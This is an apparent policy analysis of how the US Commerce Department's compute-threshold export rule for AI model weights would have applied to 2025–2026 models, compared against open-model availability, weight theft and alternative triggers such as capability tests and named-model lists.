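GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open models from the Chinese company Z.ai. They and their open rivals were three or four months behind closed models on the general indexes, but closer to seven on long or specialized tasks. It's unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly on the general index since October 2025. AISI found that the gap in hacking has narrowed, from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI gives its network attacks less weight than its short tasks because it has fewer of them, and says neither result predicts how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

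Under the preamble, GPT-4.5 would never have needed a license, since DeepSeek-R1 already had a higher score. If Claude Opus 4 was above the threshold, it would have been controlled for about two months, until the Chinese company Alibaba released a new version of Qwen3 in July 2025. Grok 4 would have been controlled for between six and seven months, until Kimi K2.5 came out. GPT-5 kept its lead for more than eight months, but it was probably below the threshold. These dates are approximate because Epoch's margins of error are larger than most of the gaps between scores.

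Under Note 2 as BIS wrote it, every model above the threshold would have stayed controlled. GPT-4.5 would have needed a license for almost 21 months, from its release until BIS deleted the entry, even though people could download a better model throughout that period.

Three to seven months is a short time for a licensing system to matter, but AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. The license requirement wouldn't have lengthened that time much, because open developers train their own models. It could only have prevented a closed model's own weights from spreading sooner. Open models can also do serious damage while they trail closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser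 into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

### Models on the wrong side of the line

The clearest mismatch is between two models released three days apart in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about four points higher than GPT-4.5 with perhaps a twelfth of the compute. The compute comparison uses Epoch's estimate, but Anthropic also told the newsletter Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wouldn't count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*). In the Transformer article, Josh You of Epoch suggests that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a Claude model older than 3.7 Sonnet. Under ECCN 4E091, a Brazilian bank could have bought a copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a license, but a copy of GPT-4.5 would have required one.

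GPT-5 is a more serious omission because, according to Epoch, it was the best model available to the public when it came out. It was also fairly typical in falling below the threshold. Epoch notes in its article on GPT-5 that most of the leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which puts those models below about 6.3 × 10^25. BIS had expected the generation trained with 10^26 operations to bring the dangerous improvement in capability, but for much of 2025 the improvement came from models below the threshold.

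Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 look like models the rule would have covered unnecessarily, since both were above the threshold but no better than R1, a free model, on Epoch's index. One reason to doubt this is that models with matching benchmark scores aren't always equally useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as the closed models that businesses pay for. If this is right, the index made R1 look like a better substitute than it was.

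Second, a buyer could have improved GPT-4.5 after receiving it. DeepSeek had just shown how much reasoning training improves a strong base model, and GPT-4.5 was one of the largest base models. An export official might reasonably care more about what a foreign laboratory could turn the model into than about how it scored when sold. Epoch's account limits this argument, because OpenAI itself apparently found reasoning training too slow and expensive for a model of that size. A well-funded laboratory might have managed it in time, but a terrorist group would not.

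The pattern probably changed in 2026. If the newest closed models all exceed 10^26 operations, the threshold now covers the leading models, along with a growing number of less capable ones.

### The line as an export trigger

The Export Control Reform Act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and flexible enough to adapt, as the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in the preamble. A published threshold is transparent. It would also have been predictable for most of the models in the table, because their developers could have seen that they were well above or well below it. The exceptions are Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, two of the best models of 2025. Their estimated training compute is within a factor of about 1.5 of the threshold, so the unsettled rules on synthetic data and discarded samples could have decided whether they were covered.

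Checking a developer's count from outside would have been very difficult. If OpenAI had declared 9 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5, Epoch's published estimates could not have disproved it. They could have exposed only a gross understatement, such as a claim that Grok 3 had used 10^24. BIS would have needed the company's training logs and chip records, which it could demand in an investigation but would not have received routinely under License Exception AIA.

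A fixed compute threshold covers more models as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3 as the first model above 10^26 operations and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It concludes that governments will have to deal with many models or keep raising their thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. BIS had wanted to control only the most advanced models. By 2030 most models above its threshold would be several generations old, and Note 2 would exempt them only if the compute needed to match the best open model also rose.

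GPT-5 also shows that the rule was vulnerable to evasion, although OpenAI had no need to evade it because BIS had stopped enforcing it three months earlier. The company apparently stayed below the threshold for ordinary commercial reasons and still released the best model on the market. A developer that wanted to avoid a license could have done the same in 2025 with little disadvantage. By late 2026, competitors were again making large training runs, so a developer that stayed below the threshold would probably have had a weaker model than theirs.

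The threshold did worst on foreign availability. Under the note as enacted, BIS would have controlled GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 while a Chinese model with similar or better scores was free to download. The preamble's version would have exempted both, Grok 3 only narrowly.

### Licensed exports and theft

A license requirement works on companies that apply for licenses or fear punishment for not applying, but not on thieves. BIS worried about both sales and theft, and wrote in the preamble that sending weights anywhere abroad increases the risk of "theft or diversion", even if the recipient is trustworthy and in an allied country.

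The storage conditions of License Exception AIA, the rule's main protection against theft, applied only to copies sent abroad. A developer could have kept Grok 4's weights on a poorly secured server in Virginia without breaking the rule.

The threshold's omission of GPT-5 matters more for theft than for licensed sales. Leading closed developers rarely sell copies of their best weights, so few foreign companies would have bought GPT-5's even without a license requirement. But OpenAI could have stored the weights in foreign data centers without meeting the security conditions when the model was most worth stealing. BIS could have reduced this problem by setting a lower threshold for secure storage than for the presumption of denial. That would have raised costs for more developers, but it wouldn't have stopped them from doing business abroad.

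Someone who steals a leading closed model gains a few months' lead over people who wait for an open one. Security therefore matters most in the first months after training, including the time before release. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to usually become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

### Other triggers for weight exports

Few people have proposed triggers specifically for exports of weights. The proposal closest to the existing BIS rule is the test described in the rule's preamble, under which a closed model needs a license if it is more capable than every model with published weights. This test handles foreign availability better than an operation count, and GPT-5 would have needed a license if BIS had used it without a compute threshold.

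But such a test is harder for an exporter to apply. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were less than one point apart on Epoch's index, while the margin of error for each covered about eight points. A general index can also hide differences in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Judging by the lags in 2026, an open model might catch up with a closed one on the general index two or three months before it caught up in hacking. BIS would then have lifted the control while the closed model was still ahead in the skill that worried officials.

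Tests of specific dangers avoid that problem. Heim and Koessler wanted restrictions to depend on such tests, and AISI has shown that evaluators can run them cheaply. One attempt at its 32-step network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so AISI's usual ten attempts per model would cost under $1,000, not counting the work of building the test. A government laboratory could run the tests itself, which would make it harder for developers to produce low scores on purpose. It could also test open models and exempt a closed model that was no more dangerous than they are.

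Choosing a passing score that lasts is difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and once models reach the maximum, a test can't show which of them is more dangerous. AISI's results also differ by method, with GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on network attacks. The institute thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them. Exporters could plan around this kind of trigger only if the government published the test, or at least the standard, well before the weights were due to be exported. The government would also have to test open models regularly, which the voluntary review of 2026 doesn't do, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

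The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 used the simplest trigger, a list of named models. A developer that receives such a letter knows which weights need a license, and officials can check whether a shipment is covered without measuring anything. But the developer can't know in advance which models will be named, and the list soon goes out of date. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months of the letter about Fable 5, so BIS would have needed either a new letter for each version or a rule on how much a model must change before it counts as a different one. Naming models also doesn't require officials to consider foreign alternatives, though they could compare a model with the best open one before listing it.

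Mayer Brown suggested a temporary control-list entry with published "technical parameters", which would apply to every developer and so be less arbitrary than a letter. How well it worked would depend on the parameters. BIS could, for instance, use compute only to decide which closed models to test, and require a license for those that showed a dangerous ability no published model had. A filter of 10^25 operations would have selected GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for testing, as well as Grok 4, if Epoch's estimates are right. Epoch had identified 33 models above that level by mid-2025, few enough to test. A small closed model trained on a larger model's answers could still have escaped testing, unless BIS also counted the compute used to train the larger model.
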